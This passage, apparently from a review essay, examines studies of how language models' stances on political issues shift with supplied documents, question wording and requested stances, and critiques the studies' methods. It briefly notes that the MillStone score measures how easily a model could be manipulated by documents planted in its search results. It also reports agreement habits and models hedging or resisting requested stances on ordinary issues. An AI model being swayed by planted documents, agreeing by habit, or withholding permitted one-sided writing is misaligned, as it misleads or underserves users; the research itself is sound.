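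Some baselines suggest a fault in the prompts. On medical marijuana, the five models were within ten points of each other and averaged 83.3% in favor, or five sixths, as they would if every model gave the same answer to five of the six prompts and the opposite answer to the other. A labeling mistake would explain this. One of the templates mentions the position against first but still assigns A to the position in favor, while the worked example that Gemini received assigns A to the position against. On an issue with this mistake, even a model that always followed the documents would appear to move by only two thirds of the scale.

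A single document sometimes outweighed several others. When given only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, Llama 3.1 405B opposed the law every time. When one of the arguments was in favor, it opposed the law only 6.7% of the time. The model therefore wasn't just following the majority of the documents. The lone argument may have been much better than the rest, or the model may have already favored the law, so that one supporting document was enough for it to express that view.

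Documents occasionally had the opposite of their intended effect. Arguments against banning TikTok made Llama 3.1 8B 12.2 points more favorable to a ban. Opus had 26 such shifts, many more than any other model, but its refusals can produce them artificially. If a model refuses most of the time at first, its share of answers in favor can rise just because it starts answering.

### The wording of the question

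MillStone needs neutral prompts because the wording of a question can also favor one side. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) reports a small early test of this in an appendix. The model was a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and answered from pages it found. The OpenAI researchers picked well-known conspiracy theories and common misconceptions and wrote three questions about each. For the moon landing, the skeptical question was "Could the moon landing really be fake?", the neutral one was "When did the moon landing happen?" and the affirming one was "Why did the government fake the moon landing?"

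The paper reports 60 questions on 20 topics, though its table lists 21. Three sizes of WebGPT answered the questions. The researchers marked an answer inaccurate if they could not easily verify more than about a quarter of its main claims, and separately recorded whether it affirmed or refuted the belief.

Models of all three sizes seemed to give inaccurate answers more often when the question affirmed a belief. But there was no clear sign that their answers mirrored the question's stance. The models refuted the beliefs more often than they affirmed them, and the largest model did so most often. Nakano and colleagues consider the sample too small for firm conclusions. The questions also differ in more than stance, since a model can say when the moon landing happened without mentioning any conspiracy. WebGPT also chose its own sources, so a slanted question could have led it to slanted pages.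 MillStone avoids that problem by supplying the documents.

Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues did find mirroring in a much larger test, *Framing the Narrative* (2026). They asked ten models about ten political topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, without supplying documents. In one condition, two versions of a question differed only in loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The answers differed by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale, in the direction the terms implied. Changing the terms reversed the side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven models with public weights and in 4.2% for the three closed models.

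Adding a premise, such as the pressure that immigration puts on public services, had a larger effect of 1.14 points. That figure is harder to interpret because, in the multiple-choice version, the model had to agree or disagree with a slanted statement, and agreement counted as a move toward the statement's side. A model that agrees with everything would show a very large effect, as would a sensible reader who thinks that immigration strains some services and also helps the economy. The result for loaded terms is easier to interpret, though Macmillan-Scott and colleagues point out that such terms aren't exact synonyms.

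### Default stances that resist instructions

A prompt can also specify which side the model should write for. *IssueBench* compares texts that models wrote about an issue with no stance specified, such as "capitalism", with texts about "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad". It defines default stance bias as a consistent lean when no stance is specified, and distorted stance bias as a consistent failure to express the requested stance.

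The best-performing model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote mostly positive texts on 167 of 212 issues when asked to, and mostly negative ones on 197. Two of the smaller models wrote positive texts on only about 58% of issues. All the models often hedged. On 77 issues, GPT-4o-mini's typical "positive" text also mentioned unrequested drawbacks.

On issues where GPT-4o-mini wrote a larger share of wholly positive texts by default, it tended to write a smaller share of wholly negative texts when asked for negative ones (a correlation of −0.65 across issues). A negative text with even one friendly sentence doesn't count as wholly negative, so such texts would also contribute to the correlation.

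Some of this resistance is desirable. Twenty-five of the issues concern crimes or hateful ideologies, and few people would want a model to praise domestic violence on request. Those 25 could account for more than half of the 45 issues on which GPT-4o-mini did not reliably write positively. On the other issues, such as carbon emissions or gender-inclusive language, the same resistance leaves users on one side with a weaker text than users on the other.

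### Reporting a stance without adopting it

An essay written to order need not express the writer's opinion, and neither does an accurate summary of somebody else's. MillStone's A or B can't separate a model's opinion from its reading of the documents. Three questions are involved, and a made-up letter to a newspaper shows how their answers can differ:

*Every school should require uniforms. Since Hillside School introduced them, its head teacher says, bullying has almost stopped.*

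| Question | A careful reader's answer | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| What does the letter argue? | Schools should require uniforms because they reduce bullying. | The letter |
| How well does it argue this? | Poorly. It offers one person's impression of one school. | The evidence and reasoning in the letter |
| Should schools require uniforms? | The letter is little reason to change one's mind. | Everything the reader knows, and what the reader values |

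A reader who opposes uniforms should still say without hedging that the letter supports them. "The letter suggests uniforms may have some benefits" weakens the letter's stance, and "uniforms almost eliminate bullying" presents its claim as fact. A faithful answer attributes the claim, as in "According to the letter, a head teacher says that bullying has almost stopped."

If a model chooses "uniforms should be compulsory" after reading this letter, the letter may have shifted its stance, or the model may have treated the prompt as a question about the letter. The baseline can't distinguish these explanations because it shows only how the model would answer without the letter. Opus took sides once it was given documents, which would fit the second explanation, since reporting which side a text supports doesn't require a political opinion.

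The question about what the letter argues has a correct answer even though the topic is disputed, so experimenters can score it like any other reading comprehension question. Wang, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Directional Hallucinations*. They had four small or older models answer a neutral question about each of 21,727 American political news articles, using only the article, and a program flagged sentences the article did not support. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest share of unsupported sentences, 7.8%, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had the highest, 21.3%.

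A second program labeled the unsupported sentences as left-leaning or right-leaning. It labeled 63.2% of those added to right-leaning articles as left-leaning, and Wang and colleagues conclude that models shift to the left when they depart from the source. But the program itself may have caused this result. It was trained on whole articles, on which it was only moderately accurate, and here it was applied to single sentences. It also labeled about 70% of the sentences added to left-leaning articles as left-leaning (calculated from the published figures), so the source's leaning made little difference to its labels. Running it on the sentences that the articles did support would show whether it labels most sentences as left-leaning.

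### Four readings of the same movement

Triedman and Shmatikov named their benchmark after John Stuart Mill, who argued that a free society needs people to listen to opposing views. But they decline to call a high score good. They write that the score also measures how easily someone could manipulate the model by getting a document into its search results.

A small change in a model's stance is just as ambiguous. A model that still supports school vaccine mandates after reading several arguments against them may be biased, but it may also have good reasons if the arguments are weak and the evidence it learned in training is strong. Ignoring a weak argument is sound for the same reason that distrusting a factually false passage can be.

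A large shift looks more like gullibility if the model already knew the arguments. The models were probably trained on most of ProCon's arguments, because the website is public and its arguments repeat what people have written elsewhere for years. Someone who had already weighed the case against school uniforms should not change sides on hearing it again. But a model's answer without documents may be a quick default rather than a weighed judgement, in which case the documents make it consider arguments it would otherwise not have used. The MillStone score cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

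Arguments of known quality would help tell them apart. The table gives hypothetical shifts, in percentage points, toward the side a document supports.

| Imaginary reader | Strong, in favor | Weak, in favor | Strong, against | Weak, against | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to quality | 30 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Believes whatever it reads | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Accepts only one side | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

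All three have the same average. To tell them apart, researchers would need ratings of argument quality from people who don't know the model's answers. They would also need equally good arguments on both sides, which mirrored arguments could supply. A reader whose answer doesn't shift for either side would still be hard to interpret, because there may be good reasons for its answer. Where the dispute is partly factual, comparing the answer with the expert evidence could help determine whether there are.

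### Studies that collect more of this data

In *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, Cisneros-Velarde (2026) gave five models 30 disputed questions with three to seven one-sentence arguments for one side, then swapped in arguments from other questions to test whether the content mattered. The relevant arguments raised the share of questions to which Llama 3.3 70B answered "yes" from 10% to 43%, but the gain disappeared with the unrelated ones.

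The control gave a different result for Gemma 3 4B when the prompt stated that the model had already agreed with each argument. The model then agreed with the final conclusion just as often when the arguments came from another question in the same category, such as politics, so its shift seems to reflect a habit of agreeing. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) likewise found that the same content influenced models more when the prompt presented it as their own earlier judgement, though this effect was much weaker in newer models. The swapped arguments in the control were also off topic, so it tests only for relevance and can't show whether a model can tell a good argument from a bad one.

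Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, come closest to separating the quality of an argument from its conclusion. They repeated four political psychology experiments with ten models. Two of the experiments asked for an opinion on a policy and for ratings of the arguments on each side, and one of the two varied the strength of the arguments. They checked whether a model favored a policy more in the conditions where it rated the supporting arguments above the opposing ones. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated.

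The models' opinions followed their own ratings of the arguments less closely than people's did. Tau was 0.79 in one experiment and 0.90 in the other for people, 0.67 and 0.66 for OpenAI's o3-mini, and only 0.38 and 0.39 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The closer match doesn't make people better judges, because someone who likes a policy may rate the arguments for it as strong for that reason. The models' ratings also agreed only moderately with people's in the first experiment and hardly at all in the second. Only three of the ten models answered often enough to be included in all four experiments.

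Another approach compares how models and people respond to the same arguments. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, users post an opinion and publicly mark replies that have changed it. For *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each pair from the same post, with one successful reply and one unsuccessful. Eight models played the part of the poster and judged each reply separately. They were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, and GPT-5.5 did best.

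Some models accept too many replies and others too few. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrongly accepted a reply in 37.6% of all its judgements and wrongly rejected one in 8.0%. GLM-4.7 had the opposite tendency, with 13.4% wrong acceptances and 30.9% wrong rejections. A judgement counts as wrong here if the poster reacted differently, but a poster can be stubborn or fall for a bad argument. Chen and colleagues found that people responded to confident language while the models did not, and in that case the model's error may be the better judgement.

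When a dispute is factual, a model's answers can be judged against the truth. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work on helping models tell good arguments from misleading ones when the facts are known, and notes that larger models and reasoning models are harder to persuade. That resistance is selective only if good arguments still persuade them. None of these experiments tests whether the model can state what each document argues, so a model that misread an argument would get the same score as one that understood and rejected it.
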